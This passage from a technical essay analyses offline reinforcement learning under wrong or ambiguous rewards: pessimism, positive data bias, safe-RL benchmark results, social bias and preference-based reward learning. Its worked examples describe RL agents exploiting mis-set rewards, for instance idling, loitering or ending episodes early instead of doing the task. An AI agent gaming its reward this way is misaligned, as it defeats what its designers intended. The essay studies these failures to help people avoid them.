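A clone also chooses recorded actions, but it may be less likely to stay within the data. Li and colleagues built a small grid world to show why. The agent moves on a five-by-five grid by stepping forward or turning, and it has 20 steps to reach a key. The reward is +1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava, 0 for staying at the key and −0.01 for any other move. Of the 500 recordings in the dataset, 100 follow the same optimal route to the key, and the other 400 all follow one route into the lava, where the recording ends.

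The clone takes the most frequent action in each state, so it follows the 400 recordings into the lava and gets a return of −1.19. Every action on the way is in the data, but those actions lead to a place where the data end. Cloning avoids this problem if no intervention or time limit cuts a recording short.

The offline RL algorithm in this experiment was PEVI (pessimistic value iteration), which fills in a table of values by working backwards from the last time step. At each step, PEVI assigns a minimum value to actions that do not occur in the data and subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ from the value of actions recorded $n$ times. No recorded action follows contact with the lava, so that state keeps the minimum value. The backward calculation carries this low value back through earlier steps to the point where the two routes separate. PEVI obtained the best possible return,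 0.92, with the intended reward and with zero, random and negated rewards.

For each kind of label, Li and colleagues set PEVI's minimum value below the lowest return possible with those labels. An engineer could do this from the range of the labels, without knowing the intended reward. But the comparison with cloning favours PEVI, because four-fifths of the recordings are failures. A clone trained only on the full-length recordings would also have reached the key. In this dataset, the length of a recording identifies the good behaviour, and PEVI uses this information through its treatment of missing data.

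A pessimistic algorithm can also find long-lasting behaviour that no single recording contains. The support consists of state-action pairs, so a policy can combine pieces of different recordings or keep returning to the same few states. This probably explains how the hopper stays standing, even though the recordings in hopper-random last only 22 steps on average and include few if any long episodes to copy. Each recording begins with the robot upright, and a policy that keeps returning the robot to those early postures can stay within the data for a long time.

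### When staying in the data means doing well

A hopper that stands still does poorly on its intended reward, so staying within the data is not enough for good performance. Li and colleagues therefore also need the dataset to meet a condition they call positive data bias.

The definition considers policies that approximately solve the constrained problem. For a training reward $\tilde r$ and a tolerance $\delta$, let $\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)$ contain every policy whose training return is within $\delta$ of the best that is possible inside the support, and whose discounted time outside the support is at most $\delta$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy by the intended reward. The data distribution is $1/\epsilon$-positively biased for a class of training rewards $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ if, for every $\delta\ge 0$,

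$$\max_{\tilde r\in\tilde{\mathcal R}}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)}\;\big[J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi)\big]\;\le\;\epsilon+O(\delta)$$

The data have a positive bias if, for every reward in the class, every policy that pursues that reward successfully while staying in the data has a regret of at most about $\epsilon$. A smaller $\epsilon$ means a stronger bias, and the bias is infinite when $\epsilon$ is zero. In the lava-and-key example, going to the key is the only way to stay in the data, so the bias is infinite for every reward.

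Errors in the training reward outside the data's support don't affect this condition, however large they are. The reward can even be wrong inside the support, as long as the policies it ranks highest among those that stay there are also good by the intended reward. Online RL has no comparable protection, because an exploring agent can reach the places where the reward is wrong.

Every policy that stays within the data's support maximises the zero reward, so the definition of positive bias is based on the worst of them. A dataset that is positively biased for the zero reward is therefore at least as biased for any other reward. In the experiments, however, zero rewards often did less damage than negated ones. A real algorithm is not designed to choose the worst of many equally rated policies, and its tie-breaking often favours the recorded behaviour, whereas a negated reward steers the policy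 away from the intended behaviour.

### The main theorem

The constrained problem and positive data bias together give the main result. Li and colleagues assume that the data cover the best policy $\pi^*$, which means that the coverage ratio described by Jiang and Xie is finite for that policy:

$$\sup_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}<\infty$$

Here $d^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ is how often $\pi^*$ visits a state-action pair, with later visits discounted. The data may come from any mixture of policies and need not cover any others. Then, if the algorithm is pessimistic enough and the data are $1/\epsilon$-positively biased for a class of rewards, training on any reward in that class gives, with high probability, a policy $\hat\pi$ that satisfies two bounds:

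$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\epsilon+O(\iota)$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\big(\hat\pi\text{ has left the support by step }t\big)\;\le\;\iota$$

The first bound limits regret under the intended reward, even though the algorithm never receives that reward. The second, the safety bound, limits the probability of having left the data, averaged over all time steps with less weight on later ones. For episodes of fixed length, $\iota$ limits the probability of leaving the data at any point in the episode.

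The quantity $\iota$ has three parts: the tolerance $\delta$, the largest gain in training return from loosening the constraint by $\delta$, and a statistical error that vanishes as the dataset grows. Stronger pessimism allows a smaller $\delta$. But neither more pessimism nor more data of the same kind reduces $\epsilon$, which depends on what the recordings contain.

The proof follows quickly from the earlier results. Pessimism ensures that the learned policy approximately solves the constrained problem, and positive data bias ensures that every approximate solution has low regret.

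### Where positive bias comes from

Expert recordings are the simplest case. If all the data come from an optimal policy, staying within the data means copying that policy, so the bias is infinite for any training reward. If the data come from a deterministic policy that falls slightly short of the optimum, $\epsilon$ equals the shortfall.

The result is more fragile when the expert sometimes acts at random. Suppose an expert takes a harmful action in 1% of steps and the recording continues each time. A policy that imitates the expert will take that action about as often. But because the action appears in the data, an algorithm trained on a reversed reward may choose it at every opportunity. Penalties for rare actions give some protection, but a million transitions would still include about 10,000 examples of the harmful one. Li and colleagues give this kind of data as a case in which imitation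 can work without any positive bias.

Length bias can help even when the recorded behaviour is far from optimal. It occurs when longer recordings are better ones, usually because someone or something stops the bad ones early. A supervisor may switch off a robot before it damages itself, or a simulator may end the episode when it falls. Li and colleagues give two conditions that are each sufficient. One is that every recorded action has an immediate intended reward within $\epsilon'$ of the maximum. The other is that no recorded action spoils the future by more than $\epsilon'$:

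$$V^*_r(s)-Q^*_r(s,a)\le\epsilon'$$

Here $V^*_r$ and $Q^*_r$ are the values under the best possible behaviour from that point on. The proposition as stated in the paper's appendix reverses the subtraction, which would make every dataset satisfy the condition, but the proof uses the correct order.

Hopper-medium comes close to meeting the first condition. An expert earns about 3.2 points per step over a full episode and the recorded robot earned about 3.1, so it was nearly as fast. Its main weakness was falling. A policy that moves the same way without falling will score well whatever the reward labels are. In Li and colleagues' plot of this dataset, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length. In halfcheetah, all recordings have the same length, so length cannot separate good ones from bad ones.

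In tasks with a goal, a quick success can produce a shorter recording than a long failure. So the theory treats an agent that reaches the final state in the modified Meta-World data as staying there forever, which makes a successful attempt count as longer than any failed one. With a fixed horizon, an agent that wandered until the last step would last as long as one that reached the goal, and the bias would disappear. Li and colleagues avoid this by extending the horizon by one step for successful attempts only, or by ending failed attempts one step early, as they did in the grid world.

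Positive bias can also come from the reward itself, when changes to it leave the ranking of policies intact. The standard example is potential-based shaping, which engineers use to give an agent more frequent feedback. They choose a function $h(s)$ that scores each state and add the discounted change in this score to the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[h(s')]-h(s)$$

Over a whole episode, the additions cancel in pairs. The $+\gamma h(s_1)$ from the first step cancels the $-\gamma h(s_1)$ from the discounted second step, and so on. Only $-h(s_0)$ remains, and it depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy. The individual labels may therefore differ greatly from the intended reward without changing the ranking of policies.

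Li and colleagues extend this to labels that only approximately match a shaped reward. If the error is at most $\epsilon_1$ on the data, the labels add at most $2\epsilon_1/(1-\gamma)$ to the regret. With $\gamma=0.99$ and an error of 0.01 per step, this bound is 2 points when the highest possible return is 100. Errors outside the data can be much larger without adding much regret, because the policy rarely goes there.

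### Does either a correct reward or biased data suffice?

Li and colleagues call offline RL doubly robust because it can learn a near-optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data are positively biased. They borrow the term from off-policy evaluation, where some estimators combine two models and stay accurate if either model is correct.

This holds under the theorem's assumptions, but the alternatives overlap. If the reward is correct and the data cover the best policy, every approximate solution of the constrained problem is near-optimal, so the data are positively biased for that reward by definition. A correct reward is also a special case of shaping, with $h=0$ and no error. The theorem therefore has one underlying condition, which a good reward, good data or some combination of them can satisfy.

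An engineer who doubts the reward cannot easily check this condition, because positive bias is defined in terms of the intended reward. Useful evidence has to come from outside the labels, so good performance on the training reward does not count. It would help to know, for example, that supervisors stopped every unsafe run or that only skilled operators supplied the recordings. The engineer also has to make the algorithm pessimistic enough without knowing how wrong the labels are, and the lava example shows how much the required pessimism can vary.

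*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) tests a method that learns to control blood glucose using reward labels from patients. To imitate extreme mistakes, it replaces a growing share of those labels with their negatives. Performance deteriorated significantly only when all of the labels were reversed. The paper suggests pessimism as a possible cause of this robustness, citing Li and colleagues and Shin and colleagues, but the experiment does not separate pessimism from other explanations, such as the correct labels that remain in a partly reversed set. Caution and the recorded behaviour also could not fully compensate for a completely reversed reward.

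On hopper-medium, ATAC did better with a wrong reward than with the correct one, which the theory does not predict. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the correct reward should do at least as well. One possible reason is that a reward for speed can outweigh some risk of falling, while a zero reward gives the algorithm nothing to weigh against that risk. This would fit the episode lengths, since ATAC's hopper was faster with the correct reward but fell more often.

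The proofs also leave out some difficulties of real training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore how hard it may be to find a policy that stays within the data. Their analysis of the individual algorithms uses finite tables of states and actions, whereas a hopper's positions and velocities vary continuously. A hopper policy almost never returns to exactly the same state, so which states count as familiar depends on how a neural network generalises from nearby ones. They also change details of the original analysis for some algorithms, such as allowing negative values. They exclude problems in which relaxing the constraint very slightly would permit a much higher training return, although this cannot happen with episodes of fixed length.

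The coverage assumption is also doubtful for several benchmark datasets. For example, recordings of an untrained hopper are unlikely to include everything an expert hopper does. The formal version of the theorem requires only that some policy can stay within the data and that the data cover the best such policy for the training reward. But any shortfall from the true optimum then counts towards $\epsilon$. On hopper-random, ATAC learned to do little more than stand, so $\epsilon$ must be large.

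### Why more varied data can make the reward matter more

We can add a third action, W, to the lava-and-key example. It leads to an empty corner where the agent can stay forever with an intended reward of zero. The recordings of W are harmless, and with the intended reward the agent still goes to the key. With reversed labels, W has a value of 0 and R still has a value of −9. Strong pessimism then keeps the agent out of the lava but sends it to the corner, and no value of $\lambda$ can make it choose the key. With zero labels, the corner and the key tie.

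Before the addition, only one policy could stay in the data, so the reward did not affect the choice. Now a policy can stay in the data in two places, and only the reward labels determine which one the algorithm chooses. In general, adding new kinds of behaviour to a dataset enlarges the set of policies that satisfy the constraint. This can raise the best intended return achievable with a correct reward, but it also adds bad policies that the algorithm could choose if the reward is wrong. If the dataset covers every state and action, $c(s,a)=0$ everywhere, so the constraint has no effect and the algorithm simply maximises the training reward.

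More varied data may also lead engineers to use less pessimism. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) cites earlier work which found that sufficient diversity and coverage might reduce the need for it. That makes sense if extrapolation error is the only concern. If the reward is also doubtful, engineers would be lowering $\lambda$ when the wider data have also added alternatives that a wrong reward could score too highly.

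Li and colleagues suggest that engineers with an imperfect reward could choose a dataset's coverage so that staying within the data leads to the desired behaviour. This differs from the common advice to make offline datasets as exploratory as possible. The larger losses on the medium-replay data are consistent with their suggestion, but those recordings are also much worse on average than the medium ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. A cleaner test would add recordings of new behaviour to an existing dataset and repeat the training with the same wrong rewards.

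## When staying close to the data gives the wrong behaviour

The empty corner harmed the agent only when the labels were wrong. But pessimism can also cause failure when the reward is correct, if the behaviour that can continue longest within the data is not the one the designers want. Li and colleagues focus on datasets whose bias is helpful, but they warn that offline RL can fail even with the right reward when the bias conflicts with the user's intention.

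### A correct reward that leads to idling

Suppose a robot arm must put a part in a box. The reward is +1 for success and 0 for every other step, and the discount factor is 0.9. The operators stopped each recording as soon as the part was in the box, but they also recorded long stretches in which the arm stood still. Standing still leaves the arm in the same state, so a policy can idle forever using only states and actions that appear in the data, even though every recording is finite.

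If the algorithm treats whatever follows the end of a recording as unknown and values it at $-\lambda$, then

$$Q(\text{finish})=1-0.9\lambda,\qquad Q(\text{idle})=0$$

The arm finishes the task only while $\lambda$ is below about 1.1. At $\lambda=2$, finishing has a value of −0.8, so the arm stands still beside the box. Every reward label is correct, but the algorithm penalizes success as it would penalize falling into lava, because the recording stops in both cases. Distance from the goal makes no difference, since discounting shrinks the reward and the penalty by the same factor.

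In the lava-and-key example, reversed labels required a $\lambda$ above 11.1. An engineer who chose 12 as a precaution against them would make this arm idle. At a discount factor of 0.99 the thresholds are even further apart, with reversed labels requiring a $\lambda$ above about 101 and the arm idling above about 1.01. Raising the reward for success to $B$ would help, because it moves the idling threshold to $B/0.9$, but the engineer would be distorting a correct reward to compensate for the way the recordings end.

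Marking success as a terminal state is better. The value after success is then zero instead of $-\lambda$, so finishing is worth 1 however pessimistic the algorithm is. The agent can now stay within the data by completing the task.

*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for RL environments, distinguishes this kind of ending from truncation, where the episode could have continued but time ran out. After truncation, the algorithm still has to estimate the value of what would have followed. If a dataset records only that an episode ended, someone has to decide later which kind of ending it was.

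### Recording conventions as part of the specification

If failures are marked as terminal, a policy can also stay within the data by failing. For this reason, Li and colleagues deleted the falls from the hopper data but marked successes in Meta-World as terminal. Both choices meant that staying within the data amounted to doing the task, and both required knowing which endings were good. So the algorithms received some information about the task through the treatment of endings, even though the wrong rewards contained none.

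Researchers in imitation learning had already met a similar problem. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, notes that many programs wrongly gave terminal states a value of zero while learning a reward for all the others. The agent then prolonged its episodes if the learned reward was positive and ended them early if it was negative. Two of the tasks expose this. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third, which ends the episode. The reward for each step is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards ending episodes early looks excellent on the second task but fails the first.

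*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found that agents with negative rewards learned to complete some simple tasks without demonstrations, only because finishing ended the penalties. Agents with positive rewards did not complete them.

Human supervision can create the same ambiguity. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied agents that practise under a supervisor with an emergency stop. This setting is not offline. In one task, the supervisor stops a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A policy can avoid this by landing gently or by never approaching the ground. An existing method that optimises only for avoiding interventions produced a policy that stayed in the air.

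Pronovost and colleagues prove that, as avoiding interventions comes to dominate that method's objective, it amounts to maximising a zero reward, with a preference for varied actions, among the policies that never trigger a stop. This closely resembles the constrained problem that pessimism creates. They measure how informative a supervisor is by the gap in intended return between the best and worst policies that never trigger a stop. Only one such policy remains if the supervisor stops every departure from the best action, but many remain if the supervisor blocks just a single bad action. So the runs that continued must have been doing the task as well as staying safe.

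### Is offline RL "intrinsically safe"?

A lander that never lands can still be safe, and Li and colleagues claim safety as a separate benefit of offline RL. They call offline RL "intrinsically safe" when the data are safe, whatever the reward labels. Their corollary applies when the data contain only safe states and some safe policy stays within those states. Under these conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm produces a policy that, with high probability, visits only safe states.

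Li and colleagues consider the conditions mild because the people who produced the data need not have behaved safely; engineers can delete the unsafe parts afterwards. But deletion can break the second condition. If every recorded route through a building crosses a wet floor and an engineer deletes those steps, a robot that has to keep moving may have no way to stay within the remaining data, in which case the corollary guarantees nothing.

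Where the conditions hold, a pessimistic algorithm can learn to avoid harm without seeing examples of it, which could be a considerable benefit. A supervisor can step in before the harm occurs, and the lack of data on what would have followed is enough to deter the agent. Many people assume that RL needs examples of failure as well as success, and dedicated methods for safe offline RL usually learn from labelled violations. Li and colleagues point out that collecting such examples can be unethical. It could mean harming patients to train a system that avoids harming them, or gathering hateful speech to train one that doesn't produce it.

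To test the corollary, Li and colleagues used 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, in which a simulated point robot or car presses buttons, follows a circle, reaches goals or pushes objects, each at two levels of difficulty. Each transition has a reward and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every transition with a non-zero cost and trained ordinary ATAC and PSPI agents on the rest. They then compared these agents with the best dedicated safe method on each dataset, excluding behaviour cloning. The safe methods had the full data, and most also received a limit on total cost.

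*FAWAC* (2024) explains that, in the same family of benchmarks, the normalised cost is an episode's total cost divided by the permitted total. The benchmark averages this score over limits of 20, 40 and 80, which is the same as dividing by 34.29 for an agent that ignores the limit. A score of 1 or less counts as safe, so such an agent may incur a cost of 34 per episode and still count as safe. The table gives reward and cost for nine of the 16 datasets.

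| Dataset | ATAC reward | ATAC cost | PSPI reward | PSPI cost | Best safe method, reward | Best safe method, cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.55 | 2.30 | 0.45 | 2.55 | 0.40 | 1.31 |
| PointPush1 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| PointButton1 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 0.13 | 1.35 |
| CarPush2 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.07 |
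| PointCircle1 | 0.40 | 2.79 | 0.34 | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PointCircle2 | 0.61 | 4.45 | 0.55 | 2.84 | 0.64 | 1.05 |
| CarCircle1 | 0.66 | 5.51 | 0.64 | 5.92 | 0.60 | 1.73 |
| CarCircle2 | 0.64 | 5.96 | 0.64 | 5.99 | 0.66 | 2.53 |

Of the 16 datasets, ATAC stayed within the limit on nine, PSPI on six and the best dedicated method on seven. Li and colleagues call this comparable performance, which is fair by that count. ATAC earned less reward than the dedicated method on four of the six datasets where both were safe. It is also hard to call ATAC intrinsically safe, because it exceeded the limit on seven datasets even though its training data contained no costly transitions.

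*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, also tested the omitted clone, a policy that imitates only the safe recordings, and reports costs below the limit on all tasks. On safety alone, imitating filtered data did better than pessimism. But imitation doesn't guarantee safety either. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) notes that a policy fitted to safe transitions can still give some probability to behaviour outside them.

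ATAC and PSPI both failed on all four circle tasks. On CarCircle2, ATAC's total cost was about 204 per episode. Li and colleagues suggest that these datasets make safe policies hard to learn, since the dedicated methods also struggled. But one of those methods was safe on PointCircle1 and earned more reward than ATAC. The benchmark's imitation results also suggest that the data contain usable safe behaviour.

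The task may be part of the explanation. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes the circle tasks in a related simulator, where the agent earns reward for moving along a circle and incurs a cost when it leaves a safe region. If the SafetyGymnasium versions work the same way, the reward can lead the agent across the boundary, and deleting the transitions that incurred a cost removes the data on what happens there. Only pessimism then keeps the agent inside, and it may fail if the neural network extends the high values it learned near the boundary to the other side.

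Li and colleagues tried four pessimism settings for each dataset and reported a safe agent if any setting produced one, so their failure on the circle tasks means that none of the four worked there. They describe the results as preliminary and expect a better filter to help. Such a filter could discard whole recordings, as the imitation test did, so that the remaining ones show how a safe run continues.

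### Who decides what counts as unsafe

An engineer who uses such a filter because the reward is doubtful has to trust the cost labels instead. If a sensor misses collisions from behind, those collisions stay in the data, and a pessimistic algorithm won't penalize the actions that led to them, because those actions are in the data too.

This may still be a good exchange. People only have to label whether a transition is unsafe, which they may find easier than judging how good it is. They also don't have to identify the action that caused the harm, because a pessimistic algorithm gives a low value to the missing continuation, which lowers the value of the earlier actions that lead to it. But if they mark a safe transition as unsafe, they waste data and may remove the only safe way to continue. An unsafe transition marked as safe stays in the data that the algorithm keeps the policy close to.

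Other approaches to safe offline RL also need information about what is safe. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use recorded data to build a "shield" that restricts a policy to actions that are safe with high probability, but their method requires a specification of which states are safe and unsafe. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) observes that a cost function that reflects human values is often difficult to write, and proposes asking people to label behaviour as safe or unsafe. Like a learned reward, those labels come from human judgement, and a model fitted to them can make the same kinds of mistakes.

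### Social bias that relabelling does not remove

The data can also contain behaviour that the designers do not want repeated but that nobody labelled as a violation. Li and colleagues warn that pessimistic algorithms may preserve gender, racial and other social biases in recorded decisions, and that changing the reward will not easily correct these biases.

For example, suppose a bank's records contain 10,000 refusals and four approvals for applicants from one district. After an audit, an engineer relabels the data so that approving these applicants earns an average reward of 0.4 and refusing them earns 0. A pessimistic algorithm that subtracts $1/\sqrt n$ for an action recorded $n$ times then computes

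$$\text{approve: }0.4-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt4}=-0.1,\qquad \text{refuse: }0-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{10{,}000}}=-0.01$$

It still refuses them. The new reward ranks the decisions correctly, but the old policy determined how many examples of each the data contains. The engineer would have to raise the reward for approval above 0.49 to change the outcome. If the data contained no approvals, there would be no approval reward to raise.

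Less pessimism would give the new reward more effect, but it would also bring back the guessed values that pessimism is meant to control. Collecting new data would address the problem more directly, for instance through a trial in which the bank approves more of these applicants. Li and colleagues recommend documenting how a dataset was collected and cleaned so that users can judge whether it is suitable. Their warning follows from the mechanism, but they did not test it on data about people.

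### Decisions whose reasons are missing from the record

A dataset can mislead even when it contains many examples of every action and all its labels are accurate. This happens when the person who acted knew something that the record leaves out. For example, a surgeon might operate only on patients who look strong enough, without writing that judgement down. The records then show excellent results for surgery, and a policy trained on them may recommend it to everyone. Statisticians call the missing information an unobserved confounder, because it affects both the action and the result.

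*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with a walking robot. When the robot is unstable, it needs to take either a small or a big step to recover, and the size it needs varies at random. The right size earns +1 and the wrong one −1. A competent demonstrator sees which size is needed and always chooses it, but the data include only the robot's position, its stability, the step and the reward. Both sizes therefore earn +1 from an unstable state in the data. A learner that cannot see which size is needed will be right half the time, so its average reward for either step is zero.

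The error also distorts the estimated value of being stable. These are the values they report for the robot at its starting position:

| Source of the estimate | Value when unstable | Value when stable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True optimal values | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Records of a competent demonstrator | 10 | 10 |
| Records of an incompetent demonstrator | −23 | −42 |

Stability appears to make no difference in the competent demonstrator's data, and appears harmful in data from someone who always takes the wrong step when unstable. More recordings of the same kind do not correct either estimate. Pessimism about rare actions doesn't help either, because both step sizes are common in the competent demonstrator's data.

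Li, Zhang and Bareinboim respond by calculating an upper limit on how good each state could be. When the demonstrator chose a different action from the one being evaluated, they assume the best possible outcome. They use these limits to guide an agent that then learns online, where it can find out which of the optimistic assumptions are false. An agent that has to remain offline cannot test them, so its designers would need to record the missing information or ask the demonstrators how they made their decisions.

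### When something pushes the policy off the data

The safety corollary also assumes that the world responds to the policy as it did when the data were recorded. A worn motor or a slippery floor can put a robot in states that the recordings do not contain, even if its policy would not normally lead there. Pessimism lowers the value of such states during training, but the data contain no examples of how to return from them.

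In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024), Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues simulated faulty joints in the hopper, the halfcheetah and a four-legged robot called ant. They trained three offline algorithms (BCQ, IQL and TD3+BC) on expert data with the correct reward. TD3+BC adds an imitation term to the online algorithm TD3. For comparison, they trained three online algorithms in the simulator.

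Each test episode began with a fixed percentage change to the strength of every joint, up to 30% either way for the hopper and halfcheetah and 50% for the ant. In one test the percentages were random. In another, a search procedure looked for the combination that reduced a policy's return the most. Each result is an average over 1,000 episodes, and the table averages the results of the three algorithms of each kind.

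| Robot | Training | No fault | Random faults | Worst faults found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | Offline | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| Halfcheetah | Offline | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| Halfcheetah | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant | Offline | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline policies are more vulnerable than online ones. Their worst-case results for halfcheetah and ant strongly support this. In halfcheetah, the offline policies kept about 6% of their return, while the online ones kept 58%. The hopper results don't support it, because both kinds of policy kept only about 15%. With random faults, the differences were modest, and the offline halfcheetah policies still earned more than the online ones.

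Training on medium data instead of expert data raised the offline policies' worst-case return from 376 to 649 on hopper, from 595 to 3,281 on halfcheetah and from −1,280 to 1,711 on ant. Ayabe and colleagues attribute this to the medium data's wider coverage. Slower movement could also have helped, particularly on halfcheetah, where the medium policies earned only half as much as the expert policies when there were no faults.

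If coverage is the reason, the recordings of stumbles and recoveries that help a robot cope with a faulty joint also make a wrong reward more dangerous.

Adding artificial faults to the training data did not solve the problem. Ayabe and colleagues changed the actions in the expert data but kept the original rewards and next states, so the altered data paired each faulty movement with the result of a healthy one. Random changes made little consistent difference to robustness. Changes based on the worst faults reduced the hopper's average return to 454 even when its joints worked normally. Recordings from robots with real faults might have helped, since they would include the results of the faulty movements. Ayabe and colleagues consider online training after the offline stage more promising, because the agent can then experience the faults and learn to correct for them.

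## How a reward learned from human preferences goes wrong

Shin and colleagues designed offline preference-based reward learning (OPRL) to turn people's choices between recorded clips into reward labels. The method cuts short segments out of the recordings, replays them in pairs and asks a person to choose between them. It then fits a reward model to the answers, uses that model to label every transition in the dataset, and passes the labelled data to an offline RL algorithm. A few answers can determine many labels, as in one maze experiment where 15 comparisons supplied the reward for a million transitions.

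### From answers to labels

The usual way to fit the reward is the Bradley-Terry model. Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward and $\hat R(\sigma)$ its sum over a segment $\sigma$. The model assumes that a person prefers segment $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$ with probability

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma_1)-\hat R(\sigma_2))}}$$

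Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts $\hat r$, usually a neural network, to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. It does so by minimising

$$-\sum \log P(\text{chosen}\succ\text{rejected})$$

An answer adds about 0.05 to this loss if the model gave it a 95% probability, and about 3 if the model gave it 5%.

The loss depends only on differences in total predicted reward between the segments that people compared. If two reward functions produce the same differences, fitting cannot distinguish them, however much they differ on other behaviour.

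### Features that always occur together

Suppose the hopper's reward is a weighted sum of forward speed and body height, and people care only about speed. In every recorded segment where the hopper is fast, its body is also high. Segment A totals 3 for speed and 3 for height, segment B totals 1 for each, and a person comparing the two chooses A.

| Weights (speed, height) | Total for A | Total for B | Probability of choosing A | Total for a tall hopper standing still (0, 5) |
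| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0.881 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0.881 | 5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 1 | 0.881 | 2.5 |

All three rewards explain the answer equally well. Ten such answers have a probability of 0.281 under each reward, and even a million would not break the tie. The weights (3, −2), which penalise height, fit just as well. Only the last column, which describes behaviour that nobody recorded, distinguishes them.

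The effect on an offline policy depends on where the features match. If speed and height are equal at every transition in the dataset, all these weightings give the algorithm identical labels to train on. The ambiguity can then do harm only if the policy leaves the data, which pessimism discourages. The ambiguity is more dangerous when the features match in the segments that people compared but differ elsewhere in the dataset, because the labels on those other transitions depend on which of the tied rewards the training happened to find.

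### Choosing which segments to compare

OPRL looks for recorded segments that separate the features, if any exist. It trains seven reward networks from different random starting points and selects the pair of segments on which they disagree most. The disagreement is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of networks that rank the first segment higher. It is 0.245 for a four-to-three split and 0 when all seven agree.

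Shin and colleagues tested actively chosen comparisons against random ones, mainly on tasks where their earlier relabelling test had shown that the reward matters. On maze2d-umaze, they started with five random comparisons and added one in each of five rounds, using the intended reward to answer them. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the intended reward scores 100, policies trained with AWR averaged 93.5 over three runs with actively chosen comparisons and 78.2 with random ones.

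The advantage is less certain than it appears from these two numbers. With an average that gives less weight to extreme runs, the gap narrowed to 96.2 for active comparisons against 89.5 for random ones. When CQL replaced AWR, random comparisons did better, scoring 87.0 against 54.8. They also did better on a traffic-merging task, by 110.1 to 89.0. After the five rounds on maze2d-umaze, the rewards learned from active and random comparisons both predicted about 82% of unseen comparisons correctly. Either much of the gap is due to chance, or a reward's prediction accuracy is a poor guide to the policy it will produce.

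In a small study with six human users on a larger maze, policies averaged 117.3 when the comparisons were actively selected and 119.8 when they were random. The intended reward gave 134.6. Shin and colleagues think each user's pool of 100 labelled comparisons was too small for selection to help. All six users also taught a ball to circle an open maze anticlockwise, using recordings of it travelling between random points. Imitation could not have achieved this, because no recording contained a full circuit. Data recorded without a particular task in mind can therefore be varied enough for people to specify a new task through comparisons.

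A high score is weaker evidence of a good reward where the reward hardly matters. On hopper-medium, the policy trained on a reward learned from active comparisons scored 93.6. A constant reward, which carries no information, did slightly better on the same dataset, scoring about 104 when Shin and colleagues' results are converted to this scale.

Active selection cannot help when the features always vary together in the recordings. For segments A and B, the speed reward and the height reward both give a probability of 0.881 that a person prefers A, so their disagreement is zero and active selection gives this pair no priority. An answer about the pair would multiply the likelihood of both rewards by the same number, leaving their relative plausibility unchanged. The same holds for every other pair in the record. To learn that height is irrelevant, the engineers need a clip of a hopper moving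 fast in a crouch, or a person who tells them directly that height doesn't matter.

### The constant that comparisons cannot fix

Comparisons leave a second quantity undetermined, even when the features separate perfectly. Suppose that both segments last $k$ steps and we add a constant $c$ to the reward for every step. Both totals rise by $kc$, so the difference stays the same:

$$\big[\hat R(\sigma_1)+kc\big]-\big[\hat R(\sigma_2)+kc\big]=\hat R(\sigma_1)-\hat R(\sigma_2)$$

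The constant does not affect the fit, but it adds $100c$ to an episode of 100 steps and only $20c$ to one of 20. Suppose that a robot arm can finish a job in 20 steps with a total reward of 5, or loiter for 100 steps with a total of 0. Ignoring discounting, the totals are:

| Constant per step | Finish after 20 steps | Loiter for 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 3 | −10 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 10 |

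Any constant above 0.0625 makes loitering the better choice. *DERAIL* notes the opposite problem with a negative constant, where the agent gains by ending the episode early. For the hopper, that means falling.

In offline RL, a negative constant in the reward also increases the pessimism needed, as reversed labels did in the lava-and-key example. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant of −0.1 at each step lowers the value of staying in the data forever by 10.

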